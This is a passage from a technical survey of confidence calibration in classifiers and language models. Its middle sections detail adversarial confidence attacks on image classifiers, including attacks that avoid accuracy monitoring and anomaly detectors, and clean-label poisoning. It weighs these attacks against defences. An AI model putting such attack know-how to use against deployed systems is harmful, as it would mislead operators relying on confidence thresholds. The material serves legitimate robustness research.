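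All nine gaps are positive, but this means little because the second temperature was fitted to the same kind of target that the test uses. The size of the gaps is more informative, though the figures for sentences probably exaggerate the effect of disagreement, because the first temperature was fitted on ordinary sentence pairs and ChaosNLI consists of especially ambiguous ones. In five of the six language tests, the second temperature also gave a lower ECE against the majority labels. For BERT-base on the MNLI part, this ECE fell from 20% to 5%. The first temperature was therefore wrong for these sentences even when measured against single labels, which suggests that part of the gap comes from the shift in inputs rather than from disagreement.

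A developer also has to decide what the score should mean. For the sentence above, a score of 0.6 is right if it means the chance that a randomly chosen person would agree, but far too low if it means the chance that the majority would. The choice matters most for difficult cases. *SCALE* (2026) found that all eight models it tested for microscope images of tissue had markedly higher calibration error on images that pathologists disagreed about than on those they agreed about.

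### Tangled causes and missing records

When calibration changes in practice, it is hard to say why. The Shifts weather test changes the climate and the season together, and a new hospital can bring different patients, equipment and record-keeping. The study of the suicide-attempt score separates two of the causes. Between 2015 and 2017, the share of adolescents who reported an attempt fell by 1.2 percentage points, but according to the 2015 model, changes in their answers to the other questions should have raised it by 0.4 points. The relationship between the answers and the outcome must therefore have changed too, lowering the share by about 1.6 points. The calculation does not show why that relationship changed.

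True labels often arrive late. A hospital has to wait a month to check a prediction of death within 30 days, and the model may have drifted by then. Sometimes the labels never arrive. The Bern and Stanford data contain no times of death, so Ismukhamedova and colleagues had to estimate the 30-day outcomes from the length of stay. Acting on a score can also change the outcome. If doctors respond to a warning and save the patient, the warning looks like a false alarm in the record.

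Published evaluations cover few of the systems and sites in use. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* reviews 13 studies, 11 of which report no calibration result. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* notes that most evaluations of mammography software use one site and one device. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found only one published outside evaluation of the updated versions of the prediction tools that the software company Epic supplies to hospitals.

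Most of the medical studies above apply a model to stored research data, so they can't show how staff would have responded to its scores. Studying that would require logs from systems in use that record each score, what staff did in response and what later turned out to be true. Few operators publish such logs.

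## Attacks on the confidence of classifiers

The shifts in hospital and traffic data happened by accident, but an attacker can choose the change to an input that does the most damage. A label attack pushes an input across the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer switches from one class to another, while a confidence attack moves the input toward or away from the boundary without crossing it.

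*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) shows why accuracy monitoring misses a confidence attack, using the example of a lender that grants loans only when its model is confident that the applicant will repay. Someone who wants to bankrupt the lender could use a label attack to turn rejections into approvals, but this would lower the model's accuracy, which might raise an alarm. Many of the altered applications would also lie just across the decision boundary, where confidence scores are low, so the lender would still reject them. A confidence attack instead raises the scores of applicants whom the model already wrongly expects to repay, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

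### Reversing the ranking

Galil and El-Yaniv's attack lowers the confidence scores of right answers and raises those of wrong ones. If a change to the image would alter the answer, the attack uses a smaller change. EfficientNet-B0, one of the ImageNet networks they tested, classified 77.7% of the images correctly both before and after the attack. With full access to the network and a perturbation budget of 0.005 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 (about 1.3 of the usual 255 steps), the attack raised the AURC from 0.069 to 0.553. Almost all of the 20% most confident answers were then wrong.

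This is close to the worst possible result. If a classifier has an error rate $r$ and all its errors rank first, the error rate among the accepted answers is 1 up to a coverage of $r$, and $r/c$ at any higher coverage $c$. The area under the curve is then

$$\text{AURC}_{\max}=r+\int_r^1\frac{r}{c}\,dc=r\,(1-\ln r).$$

For an error rate of 22.3%, the maximum is 0.558. Random scores would give 0.223, so the network's confidence scores after the attack were far worse than random ones.

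Networks designed to abstain are also vulnerable. SelectiveNet has a separate output that learns which inputs to answer. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked a version that answered 77.8% of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. At the same coverage, the attack raised the share of wrong answers from 0.67% (about 52 images) to 8.29% (about 645). The network made only 646 errors across all 10,000 images, so nearly all of them were now among the answers it was supposed to be confident in. The most damaging version of the attack targeted the ordinary softmax score rather than the output that decides whether to answer.

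Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked networks using only their predicted labels, by computing the changes on ten networks of their own. With a larger budget of 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps, this raised EfficientNet-B0's AURC to 0.301, still worse than random. The AURC of a ResNet-50 rose higher, to 0.457, probably because the ten substitutes were also ResNet-50s.

The attacker needs to know which of the classifier's answers are right, which is a serious limitation. In many settings, there may be nobody who knows the true label of every input, and anyone who did would have little use for the classifier. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that another accurate model could supply the labels. They also point out that some attackers don't care which answers are right. An attacker who wants to harm a lender, for example, would only need to raise the confidence score of every approval and lower that of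 every rejection.

Deep ensembles, which did well on shifted inputs, offer some protection. The table shows the AURC of a single ResNet-50 and of ResNet-50 ensembles when the attacker has full access. The last row comes from the formula above.

| Perturbation budget, in brightness steps | One network | Three | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.063 |
| 0.013 | 0.086 | 0.074 | 0.071 | 0.069 |
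| 0.13 | 0.269 | 0.177 | 0.155 | 0.134 |
| 1.3 | 0.555 | 0.533 | 0.523 | 0.511 |
| Worst possible | 0.582 | 0.565 | 0.559 | 0.556 |

An ensemble of ten networks halves the AURC compared with a single network at a budget of 0.13 brightness steps, but makes little difference at 1.3 steps. The advantage at the smaller budget may also be of limited use, because an ordinary image file stores brightness in whole steps. A change of 0.13 steps would disappear when the attacker saved the image, so the advantage matters only if the attacker can alter the numbers after the system has loaded the file. Monte Carlo dropout was somewhat more resilient than the plain softmax score when the attacker had no access to the network, but with full access and the largest budget, it gave one of the two architectures no protection.

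### Four aims and a worst case

Galil and El-Yaniv mainly studied ranking. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) turned to calibration in *Calibration Attacks*, where they distinguish four aims:

- An underconfidence attack lowers every score.
- An overconfidence attack raises every score.
- A maximum miscalibration attack lowers the scores of right answers and raises those of wrong ones, as Galil and El-Yaniv's does.
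- A random confidence attack gives each input a random target score, so the scores look plausible but mean little.

The third aim produces the largest possible ECE. Suppose a classifier with $K$ classes has an accuracy of $q$. Its top score can't fall below $1/K$, so a right answer is underconfident by at most $1-1/K$, while a wrong answer is overconfident by at most 1. Weighting these by their shares gives

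$$\text{ECE}_{\max}=q\Bigl(1-\frac1K\Bigr)+(1-q)\cdot 1=1-\frac qK .$$

With 100 classes, the maximum is at least 0.99 regardless of the classifier's accuracy. With two classes and 90% accuracy, it is 0.55, because the score of a correct prediction can't fall below 0.5.

Obadinma and colleagues tested the attacks on 500 images from each of three datasets. The main attacks had access to the network's output scores but not its internals. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The second column gives the ECE that would result if every score reached its target.

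| Aim | ECE if fully achieved | Measured ECE | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.052 | 0.916 |
| Underconfidence | 0.871 | 0.540 | 0.465 |
| Overconfidence | 0.119 | 0.124 | 0.996 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.991 | 0.606 | 0.502 |
| Random confidence | 0.39 | 0.558 | 0.514 |

The maximum miscalibration attack averaged about 73 queries per image. The calibration error it caused stayed well below the theoretical limit, which Obadinma and colleagues attribute to their cap on attempts. The random attack caused a calibration error above the 0.39 that uniformly random scores would give, so it must have pushed many scores past their targets, leaving right answers with systematically lower scores than wrong ones.

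The maximum miscalibration attack raised ECE from 0.019 to 0.419 on German traffic signs and from 0.035 to 0.397 on Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 classes. Vision transformers, a newer type of image network, were about as vulnerable. Larger networks usually took more queries to attack but weren't clearly better calibrated after the attack.

These attacks had a budget of 0.05, ten times that of the attack that almost completely reversed EfficientNet-B0's ranking. It is also larger than the 8/255 (about 0.03) that RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks, uses for label attacks on CIFAR images. The results therefore show how a strong attack affects ECE and don't establish that tiny changes can cause the same damage.

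Overconfidence attacks look harmless when measured by ECE because an accurate classifier makes few mistakes. They can even improve ECE. On CIFAR-100, a vision transformer was right 93.5% of the time with an average score of only 0.882. The overconfidence attack raised the average score to 0.974 and lowered ECE from 0.064 to 0.043. But the attack was also designed to raise the scores of wrong answers, which a confidence threshold is supposed to catch.

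Raising a high score takes more queries than lowering it. Obadinma and colleagues took CIFAR-100 images with scores near 0.9 and tried to move the scores by ten percentage points. On the ResNet-50, lowering the score took 8.5 queries on average and raising it took 36.5. On the transformer, the averages were 20 and 884. The softmax function explains at least part of this. With two classes, lowering the score from 0.9 to 0.8 means reducing the difference between the logits by 0.8, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 means increasing the difference by 2.4. An attacker therefore needs fewer queries to overload human reviewers with low-scoring predictions than to hide errors from them, and doesn't need to know the true labels just to overload them.

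An operator could detect a large underconfidence attack without labels, since the average score drops from 0.92 to 0.47. But fog or a new camera can also lower scores, so the operator would still have to find the cause. An attacker who alters only a few selected inputs would barely move the average.

### Detection and transfer

Some detectors look for traces of an attack in an image or in the network's internal features. Obadinma and colleagues tested three that work well against label attacks. LID examines how an input's neighbours are spread in the network's feature space. Another detector measures how far the input's features are from those of the training classes, and the third looks for unusual frequencies. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for separating attacked images from unaltered ones. The CIFAR-100 attacks used only the network's output scores, while the traffic-sign attacks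 had full access to the network.

| Detector | CIFAR-100, label attack | CIFAR-100, maximum miscalibration | Traffic signs, label attack | Traffic signs, maximum miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 90.1 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 87.0 |
| Distance from training classes | 99.8 | 89.4 | 100 | 92.9 |
| Frequencies | 100 | 71.6 | 99.4 | 99.0 |

Detection was usually worse for confidence attacks, but how much worse depended heavily on the dataset and the attack. The frequency detector still found almost all attacks on traffic signs, but overconfidence attacks with access only to the scores were the hardest for it to detect, with an AUROC near 50% on all three datasets. Many images already have a score close to 1, so such an attack may hardly need to change them. Maps of the image regions that the network relied on also looked almost the same before and after an attack, so a person inspecting them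 would probably not notice it.

Obadinma and colleagues then tested whether an underconfidence attack designed for the vision transformer also worked on a ResNet. It raised the ResNet's ECE from 0.051 to 0.104 without full access to the transformer, and to 0.196 with full access. When they averaged the two networks' probabilities, the attack raised ECE from 0.028 to 0.091 without full access, and to 0.048 with it. Judged by ECE alone, the ensemble seems fairly robust to the full-access attack.

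The ensemble looked fairly well calibrated under the full-access attack only because it was wrong much more often than before. Its average score was 0.637 and its ECE was 0.048. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average score and accuracy, so the ensemble's accuracy can't have been above 0.685. Before the attack, it was at least 0.892. An attack on one network's confidence can thus change the labels an ensemble assigns. This one left the transformer's own answers unchanged but brought them close to the decision boundary, where a small contribution from the other network could change the joint answer.

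### Unfamiliar inputs and poisoned training data

An attacker who wants a system to accept an input from a novel class has to raise the input's confidence score. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of attack in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*. They used RobustBench networks that had learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10 through adversarial training, which means learning from attacked images with their correct labels. They altered 800 images from ten other classes in CIFAR-100 and 800 handwritten digits to make the networks more certain about them, but did not alter the CIFAR-10 images.

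RobustBench labels each network with the first author and year of the paper it comes from. The table shows the AUROC of three of these networks at separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones, before and after an attack with a budget of 8/255.

| Network | New CIFAR-100 classes: before | After | Digits: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal 2021 | 0.830 | 0.676 | 0.777 | 0.745 |
| Cui 2023 | 0.816 | 0.651 | 0.602 | 0.541 |
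| Xu 2023 | 0.840 | 0.348 | 0.943 | 0.914 |

Ledda and colleagues regard the networks as robust because the attacks made detection worse without destroying it, as attacks on undefended networks had done in their earlier work. Whether that is fair depends on the definition of robustness. If robustness means a small drop, Cui 2023 did well on digits, but it could hardly recognise them as unfamiliar even before the attack. If it means that detection stays useful under attack, only Xu 2023 qualifies on digits. On the new CIFAR-100 classes, however, the same network accepted every attacked unfamiliar image at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. Testing a detector on a single set of outliers can therefore be misleading. The study also left out attacks that make familiar images look unfamiliar so that the system rejects them.

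An attacker can also poison the training data. Obadinma and colleagues describe a method by Huimin Zeng and colleagues (2023) that does this to make the network highly confident around chosen unfamiliar inputs. The original labels stay the same, which is why researchers call this clean-label poisoning. Unlike with label noise, relabelling the data would not remove the problem. The attack is meant to undermine uncertainty estimates designed to withstand altered inputs, since the attacker doesn't have to alter inputs once the system is in use. A general calibration test would probably miss the attack unless the test included the chosen inputs.

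### Recalibration and other defences

Obadinma and colleagues tested a range of defences against the maximum miscalibration attack. The table shows ResNet-50 results. Accuracy is for CIFAR-100.

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before attack, CIFAR-100 | ECE after, CIFAR-100 | ECE after, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 | 0.419 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 | 0.396 |
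| A temperature for each image | 88.0% | 0.068 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Spline recalibration | 87.6% | 0.020 | 0.681 | 0.129 |
| Adversarial training | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 | 0.160 |
| Training on confidence attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 | 0.324 |
| AAA | 88.0% | 0.038 | 0.225 | 0.071 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 | 0.097 |

Temperature scaling can't undo this attack, because it moves all confidence scores in the same direction, while right answers need higher scores and wrong answers need lower ones. Choosing a temperature for each image didn't help either, even though Obadinma and colleagues fitted this method on attacked images. It can only work if the features show which way the attacker pushed the score. Spline recalibration, which fits a flexible curve to the scores, was the best method on unattacked CIFAR-100 images and the worst on attacked ones, so good calibration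 on clean data is weak evidence of resistance to attack.

AAA ("adversarial attack on attackers") slightly alters the network's outputs to mislead attackers who use the scores to guide their search. It worked well here because the attack relied on those scores. AAA doesn't change how the network responds to an altered image, so it should offer much less protection against an attacker who has the network's parameters. It also doesn't stop attackers from preparing the images on other networks, as Galil and El-Yaniv did.

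Compression scaling, Obadinma and colleagues' own proposal, moves all scores into a narrow range near the top of the scale. They divided the scale into 15 bins and usually mapped the scores into the highest three or four. With three bins, no score can be below 0.8. This method had the lowest ECE after the attack in five of six combinations of network and dataset.

Compression scaling works only if the classifier is right most of the time. If a network is right on 88% of images, scores between 0.8 and 1 are on average close to its accuracy, whatever the attacker does. If fog lowers accuracy to 60%, every score is at least 20 points above it. Compression scaling also largely keeps the order of the scores. An attack that gives wrong answers higher scores than right ones therefore still works against a system that sends the least confident cases to a person, and ECE doesn't show this.

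Another approach is to train the network to be less confident on attacked inputs, so that a system can filter them out by their low scores. According to Obadinma and colleagues, David Stutz and colleagues took this approach in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2020). It is useful against label attacks, but it could backfire against an underconfidence attack, because the attacker wants a correctly classified image to get a low score.

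### Does adversarial training protect confidence?

Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its predictions the same when someone alters the input, but it may not keep the confidence scores stable. A network might classify a photograph as a cat under every permitted change while its score ranges from 0.51 to 0.99.

In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) sorted test images by how far they had to change each one before the network's answer changed, then divided them into ten equal groups. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the network was most overconfident on the images that were easiest to attack, while ECE was close to zero for the hardest ones. ImageNet showed the same general trend, although the very easiest images were fairly well calibrated. Scores on easily attacked images also varied more between networks trained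 from different random starting points.

Qin and colleagues used this link to improve calibration. Their method sorts the training images by how easy they are to attack, then applies more label smoothing to the groups where the network is overconfident. After each round of training, it compares average confidence with accuracy in the matching group of validation images and adjusts the target for the correct class:

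$$\text{new target}=\text{old target}-\alpha\,(\text{confidence}-\text{accuracy}).$$

For example, if confidence is 0.90, accuracy is 0.80 and $\alpha=0.1$, a target of 1 becomes 0.99 and keeps falling while the gap remains. The images can't be sorted by confidence because a network often gives nearly all its training images a score close to 1. Qin and colleagues report better calibration than with earlier forms of label smoothing, particularly on shifted images. But the method uses attacks only to sort the data and doesn't train the network to withstand them, so the results are evidence that easily attacked images need special treatment, not that adversarial training protects confidence.

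Ledda and colleagues address that question directly, with a proof and an experiment. The proof concerns two classes. Suppose class A has a true probability of $z$ for some input, and an attacker can move the network's score by $\beta$ in either direction. If the network gives A the score $s$, training on attacked examples minimises

$$-z\log(s-\beta)-(1-z)\log(1-s-\beta),$$

and the lowest loss is at

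$$s=z-\beta(2z-1),\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad s-\tfrac12=(1-2\beta)\bigl(z-\tfrac12\bigr).$$

With $z=0.9$ and $\beta=0.2$, the score is 0.74. The equation has the same form as the one for symmetric label noise, with $\beta$ in place of the noise rate, so preparing the network for an attack that can move scores by 0.2 makes it as underconfident as 20% wrong labels would.

Ledda and colleagues conclude that attackers will find it harder to make such a network overconfident because its scores start lower, but this doesn't follow from their proof. A score of 0.74 has more room to rise than one of 0.9, and the proof takes the size of the possible movement, $\beta$, as given and doesn't show that training reduces it. They describe the theory as a guide, limited to two classes and to an idealised end point of training.

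The experiment covered 15 CIFAR-10 networks and eight ImageNet networks from RobustBench. As the theory predicts, most were underconfident on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 network with the highest accuracy under label attacks classified 93.3% of unaltered images correctly, but its confidence scores were about 27 percentage points too low on average. Attacks that raised its confidence narrowed this gap to 19 points, and attacks that lowered its confidence widened it to 34. These shifts were only seven or eight points, but the network was badly miscalibrated with or without an attack. On ImageNet, half the networks became overconfident under attack, one by 28 points.

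The underconfidence attacks in this experiment could also change the network's answers. If accuracy falls along with the confidence scores, the gap between the two grows by less than the scores fall, so the calibration figures probably understate the effect of these attacks. The tables also include only defended networks, so they show how those networks differ but not how much protection adversarial training provides.

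The other two studies do make that comparison. In Obadinma and colleagues' tests, adversarial training lowered the ECE after an attack from 0.606 to 0.431 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.419 to 0.160 on traffic signs, but it also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by nine points. It helped the vision transformer on CIFAR-100 less, lowering ECE from 0.616 to 0.519. For the ResNets, training on confidence attacks worked less well than ordinary adversarial training, but the reason is unclear because ordinary adversarial training also used a perturbation budget twice as large.

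Galil and El-Yaniv compared an ordinary EfficientNet-B0 with one trained partly on adversarial examples. They concluded that adversarial training gave no significant gain, but their figures are more mixed. With full access to the network and a budget of 0.0005, the attack raised the AURC to 0.292 for the ordinary network and 0.145 for the adversarially trained one. At a budget of 0.005, the values were 0.553 and 0.570. The training method came from *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. Its title suggests that the main goal was accuracy, so the comparison is a weak test of networks trained for defence.

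Adversarial training seems to reduce the damage when the attacker's budget is small, but how much it helps against larger budgets varies widely. This evidence doesn't fully support Ledda and colleagues' claim that no special defence is needed. Adversarial training also has drawbacks, as RobustBench networks show. In Obadinma and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, the attack raised one such network's ECE only from 0.190 to 0.209, but the network's accuracy was just 62%, and it was worse calibrated on clean images than any of the ResNet-50s in the table above.

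### Scores that only look robust

A classifier that gave every answer the same score would be immune to confidence attacks, but its scores would be useless for deciding which answers to check. Real networks can come close to giving such uniform scores. Ledda and colleagues rank their networks using entropy, which measures how evenly a network spreads its probabilities over the classes. They take the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that an attacker can produce for each image, then average it over the images. The network ranked second on CIFAR-10 was right on 86% of images with an average score of only about 0.47, and its scores move little partly because they are always low.

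Dividing all of a network's logits by a large temperature has the same effect. Every score moves toward $1/K$ and an attacker can change it less, although the network is just as easy to fool. Recalibration reverses this. In the two-class example above, adversarial training lowered a score from 0.9 to 0.74, and an attacker could move it between 0.54 and 0.94, which varies the entropy by 0.46. A temperature of 0.48 restores the score to 0.9, but the same two attacks now give 0.58 and 0.997, and the entropy varies by 0.66. Part of the apparent robustness came from the shrunken scores, so a fair comparison would first recalibrate every network on clean data.

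Extreme overconfidence can also make a network look robust to label attacks. Many attacks work out which small change to the image would increase the loss fastest. If the logits of a two-class network differ by 5, its score is 0.993 and the loss still responds slightly to changes in the image. Multiplying all the logits by ten makes the difference 50. At ordinary precision, a computer then rounds the score to exactly 1 and the loss stops responding, so the attack has no direction to follow and fails. But the decision boundary hasn't moved, so the same altered images would still fool the network. An attacker can find them by dividing the logits by ten again.

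A similar problem may explain why one network came first in Ledda and colleagues' CIFAR-10 ranking. Its confidence scores barely changed under attack, but networks of its type are known to obscure the information that such attacks need. RobustBench's most reliable estimate of this network's accuracy under label attacks comes from images prepared on other networks. Ledda and colleagues therefore mark their result for it as unreliable and suggest repeating the test with such images.

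## Tests of language models' confidence

Unlike an image classifier, a language model does not compute a confidence score with every answer. It writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes how likely every possible next token is, not how likely the finished answer is to be right. Researchers therefore have to construct a score, and there are four common ways to do it.

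### Four ways to get a score

The confidence score that takes the least computation is based on token probabilities. People usually take their geometric mean, so that long answers don't automatically score lower than short ones. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the score is 0.88. This measures how predictable the wording was, which depends only partly on whether the answer is right. A model that is certain about the capital of France may still divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris". Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and one doubtful step barely changes the mean. If 999 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.1, the score is still 0.988. Many companies also don't reveal token probabilities to their customers.

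Another confidence score is the share of repeated answers that agree with the one the model gave. The model answers the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. This takes a lot of computation, and the score fails when the model makes the same mistake every time.

Verbal confidence takes almost no extra computation and works with any model. But the model generates the number as text, like the rest of its reply, so rewording a question can change the number even if the meaning stays the same.

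The last option is a trained predictor, a separate model that estimates the chance of success from the language model's internal activations or its output so far. The predictor's estimates can become inaccurate if the tasks change or the language model is replaced.

### What is harder than with classifiers

A right answer to an open question can take many forms, so a program can't simply compare it with a label, as it can when a classifier chooses from a fixed list. Researchers often use another language model to grade the answers, and the grader's mistakes act as label noise in the test set. On questions that the tested model rarely gets right, even a few wrong answers graded as right can inflate its measured accuracy.

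Researchers also have no agreed way to measure how much an attack changes a text. They can limit changes to a photograph to a set number of brightness steps, but adding the single word "not" can reverse a question, while a complete rewrite can leave its meaning unchanged. Researchers therefore have to choose their own limit for each study of attacks on text, which makes the results hard to compare.

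Verbal confidence is also coarse. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) asked nine language models yes-or-no questions from three datasets and analysed 25 combinations of model and dataset. In the median combination, the model used only six levels of confidence and gave 58% of the cases the same level. GPT-4o-mini used two levels on one dataset.

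A system that uses a threshold must treat all cases with the same score alike. Suppose 58% of cases have a score of 0.9. A threshold of 0.9 accepts them all, and a slightly higher one sends them all to a person, so an operator whose staff can review 30% of the cases cannot set a threshold that sends them that share. Coarse scores also make the system sensitive to small shifts. If the threshold were 0.9 and a change of topic lowered the model's usual score from 0.9 to 0.85, more than half of the cases would go to the reviewers.

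Despite this, the stronger models' scores ranked the cases well. Asking for three decimals worsened the ranking in all six combinations that Sun and colleagues tried, apparently because the extra digits were noise. In one combination, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.936 to 0.580, no better than random scores would get on that dataset.

More information produces finer scores. When the models answered ten sub-questions about each case and a small regression model combined the answers, the median number of levels rose to 228 and the largest group of tied cases shrank to 3%. But each case took ten calls to the model, and ranking improved in only four of the 25 combinations. For GPT-4.1-mini, the sub-questions made ranking much worse on two of the three datasets. Asking the original question in ten different wordings improved ranking in nine combinations, with by far the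 largest gain for Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weaker models.

### A temperature fitted on other tasks

Temperature scaling can recalibrate token probabilities, such as those of the letters A to D in a multiple-choice test. As with image classifiers, the temperature may not suit new data. This matters more for a language model, because people use the same model for many tasks.

In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. All four had gone through preference alignment, which trains a model to give replies that people like and often makes it overconfident. Fitting the temperature on general instructions instead of multiple-choice questions raised the ECE of a model based on Llama 3.1 from 0.178 to 0.251. It also raised the ECE of one other model and lowered it for two. When the temperature was fitted on similar multiple-choice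 questions, the Llama model's ECE was only 0.022.

Their alternative, CALM, fine-tunes the model itself. It rewards the model for spreading its probabilities more evenly, as long as it still fits the training answers. After training on general instructions, all four models had a lower ECE on the multiple-choice questions than before, and the Llama model's fell to 0.105. However, the Mistral model's accuracy dropped from 59.8% to 51.6%. When the training questions resembled the test questions, ordinary temperature scaling gave a lower ECE than CALM for all four models. CALM is therefore mainly useful when the future tasks are unknown.

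### Calibrating on agreement between two answers

Temperature scaling needs labelled examples. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, replace the labels with agreement. The model answers each calibration question twice, and a program records 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they don't. One pair says little about its own question, but an average over many questions is informative. Suppose 1,000 first answers have a token-probability score of about 0.95, and the second answer agrees in 700 cases. The method then replaces 0.95 with 0.7. If $U$ is the original score, $B$ the recorded agreement and $S$ the true chance that another answer would agree, this works because

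$$\mathbb E[B\mid U]=\mathbb E[S\mid U].$$

The method fits a rising step curve through these averages. Afterwards, the model needs to answer each new question only once. In a second version, a small predictor first learns to estimate how likely two answers are to agree from the model's internal activations, and the curve then recalibrates the predictor's output.

Zollo and colleagues tested nine reasoning models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Nemotron families on two mathematics datasets, and six of them on three question-answering datasets. They then calibrated on one dataset and tested on another. They also calibrated on some languages and tested on others, using mathematics problems in eight languages. The table shows the average ECE.

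| Score | Maths, same dataset | Maths, other dataset | Questions, same dataset | Questions, other dataset | Maths, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 | 0.135 |
| Verbal confidence | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.398 | 0.175 |
| Token probabilities, recalibrated on agreement | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 | 0.081 |
| Learned predictor, recalibrated on agreement | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 | 0.076 |
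| Agreement among 100 answers to each test question | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 | 0.045 |

Across languages, the learned predictor had an ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. Its advantage almost disappeared when the predictor was moved from one mathematics dataset to the other. Recalibrated token probabilities became worse than the original ones, evidently because the relationship between token probability and agreement had changed. Zollo and colleagues prove that their scores become calibrated to agreement as the number of calibration questions grows, but the proof assumes that new questions come from the same distribution.

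The method in the last row did best under every shift because it involves no fitting, but it takes about 100 times as much computation per question. Its ECE measures how far agreement is from accuracy, so the 0.14 on general questions means that agreement is a biased substitute for a label there. This bias limits the approach, and collecting more pairs can't correct it, because a model's answers also agree when it repeats the same wrong one.

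The method improves ranking much less than calibration. On familiar data, the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.685 for the learned predictor with two answers per question, 0.655 for token probabilities and 0.836 for agreement among 100 answers.

### Training models to state their confidence

A developer can also train the model to give better verbal confidence. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, ask for two scores, one before the model starts reasoning and one after it has answered. The model tries each training problem several times. If it solves a problem in six of eight tries, the target for the first score is 0.75 on every try. The target for the second score is 1 after a right answer and 0 after a wrong one. For a score $p$ and a target $t$, the model receives the reward

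$$1-(p-t)^2,$$

plus a separate reward for answering correctly. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so the model earns most on average by stating its true chance of being right. A reward for correctness alone gives no such incentive, because a wrong answer costs the same whether the model claimed 100% confidence or 10%.

Finlay and colleagues trained two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics problems. They tested the second score on new mathematics problems and on three unfamiliar datasets: GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and SimpleQA (short factual questions that these models rarely answer correctly). The comparison methods, which are simplified versions of earlier ones, train a single score, given before or after the answer. For each row, the table shows the ECE of the comparison method that did best.

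| Test and model size | Before training | Reward for correctness only | Best single-score method | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 0.208 | 0.211 | 0.059 | 0.028 |
| Mathematics, 30B | 0.137 | 0.162 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| GPQA, 7B | 0.419 | 0.609 | 0.127 | 0.093 |
| GPQA, 30B | 0.248 | 0.400 | 0.090 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA, 7B | 0.276 | 0.317 | 0.121 | 0.082 |
| TriviaQA, 30B | 0.298 | 0.418 | 0.119 | 0.111 |
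| SimpleQA, 7B | 0.720 | 0.789 | 0.464 | 0.296 |
| SimpleQA, 30B | 0.887 | 0.942 | 0.374 | 0.399 |

CALIBER's advantage was clearest for the smaller model. With the larger model, it had almost no advantage on mathematics and TriviaQA and did worse on SimpleQA. Both models remained badly overconfident on SimpleQA. They answered about 5% of the questions correctly, and an ECE of 0.30 or 0.40 implies an average stated confidence of roughly 35% or 45%.

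A confidence score can also have a low ECE and still be useless. The single-score method with an ECE of 0.023 on mathematics had an AUROC of 0.508, so it gave right and wrong answers practically the same confidence. CALIBER's score was informative on the same test, with an AUROC of 0.797. On GPQA, though, the smaller CALIBER model had an AUROC of only 0.585 and a Brier score of 0.246 (here the mean squared gap between the stated confidence and 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one). It answered 38.2% of the questions correctly, so stating 38.2% every time would have given a better Brier score of 0.382 × 0.618 = 0.236. The model's calibration carried over to these science questions, but its confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

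To test whether the choice of targets mattered, Finlay and colleagues swapped them. The smaller model's ECE on mathematics hardly changed, but both models had higher ECE on all three unfamiliar datasets. On TriviaQA, for example, the larger model's ECE was 0.256 instead of 0.111. With swapped targets, all eight answers in the example above would have a target of 0.75 for the final score, so training would not teach the model to look for mistakes in a particular answer. Even with the original targets, the second score differed only modestly from the first. On unfamiliar data, the smaller model raised its confidence by 5 percentage points on average after right answers and lowered it by 3.6 after wrong ones.

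### When the rewards are wrong

In this kind of training, a wrong reward plays the part of a wrong label. Suppose a grader rejects a share $a$ of the right answers, perhaps because of their formatting, and accepts a share $b$ of the wrong ones. An answer that is right with probability $p$ then earns the reward for correctness with probability

$$\tilde p=(1-a)\,p+b\,(1-p).$$

If the grader's verdicts also serve as the confidence targets, the squared-error reward is highest when the model states $\tilde p$, the probability that the grader accepts the answer, instead of $p$, the probability that the answer is right. A grader that rejects 10% of right answers and makes no other mistakes trains the model to state 0.855 where 0.95 would be correct. Accepting 10% of wrong answers instead raises the stated confidence, most of all on hard questions, where 0.05 becomes 0.145. These values assume that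 the model learns the grader's error rates rather than memorising individual verdicts.

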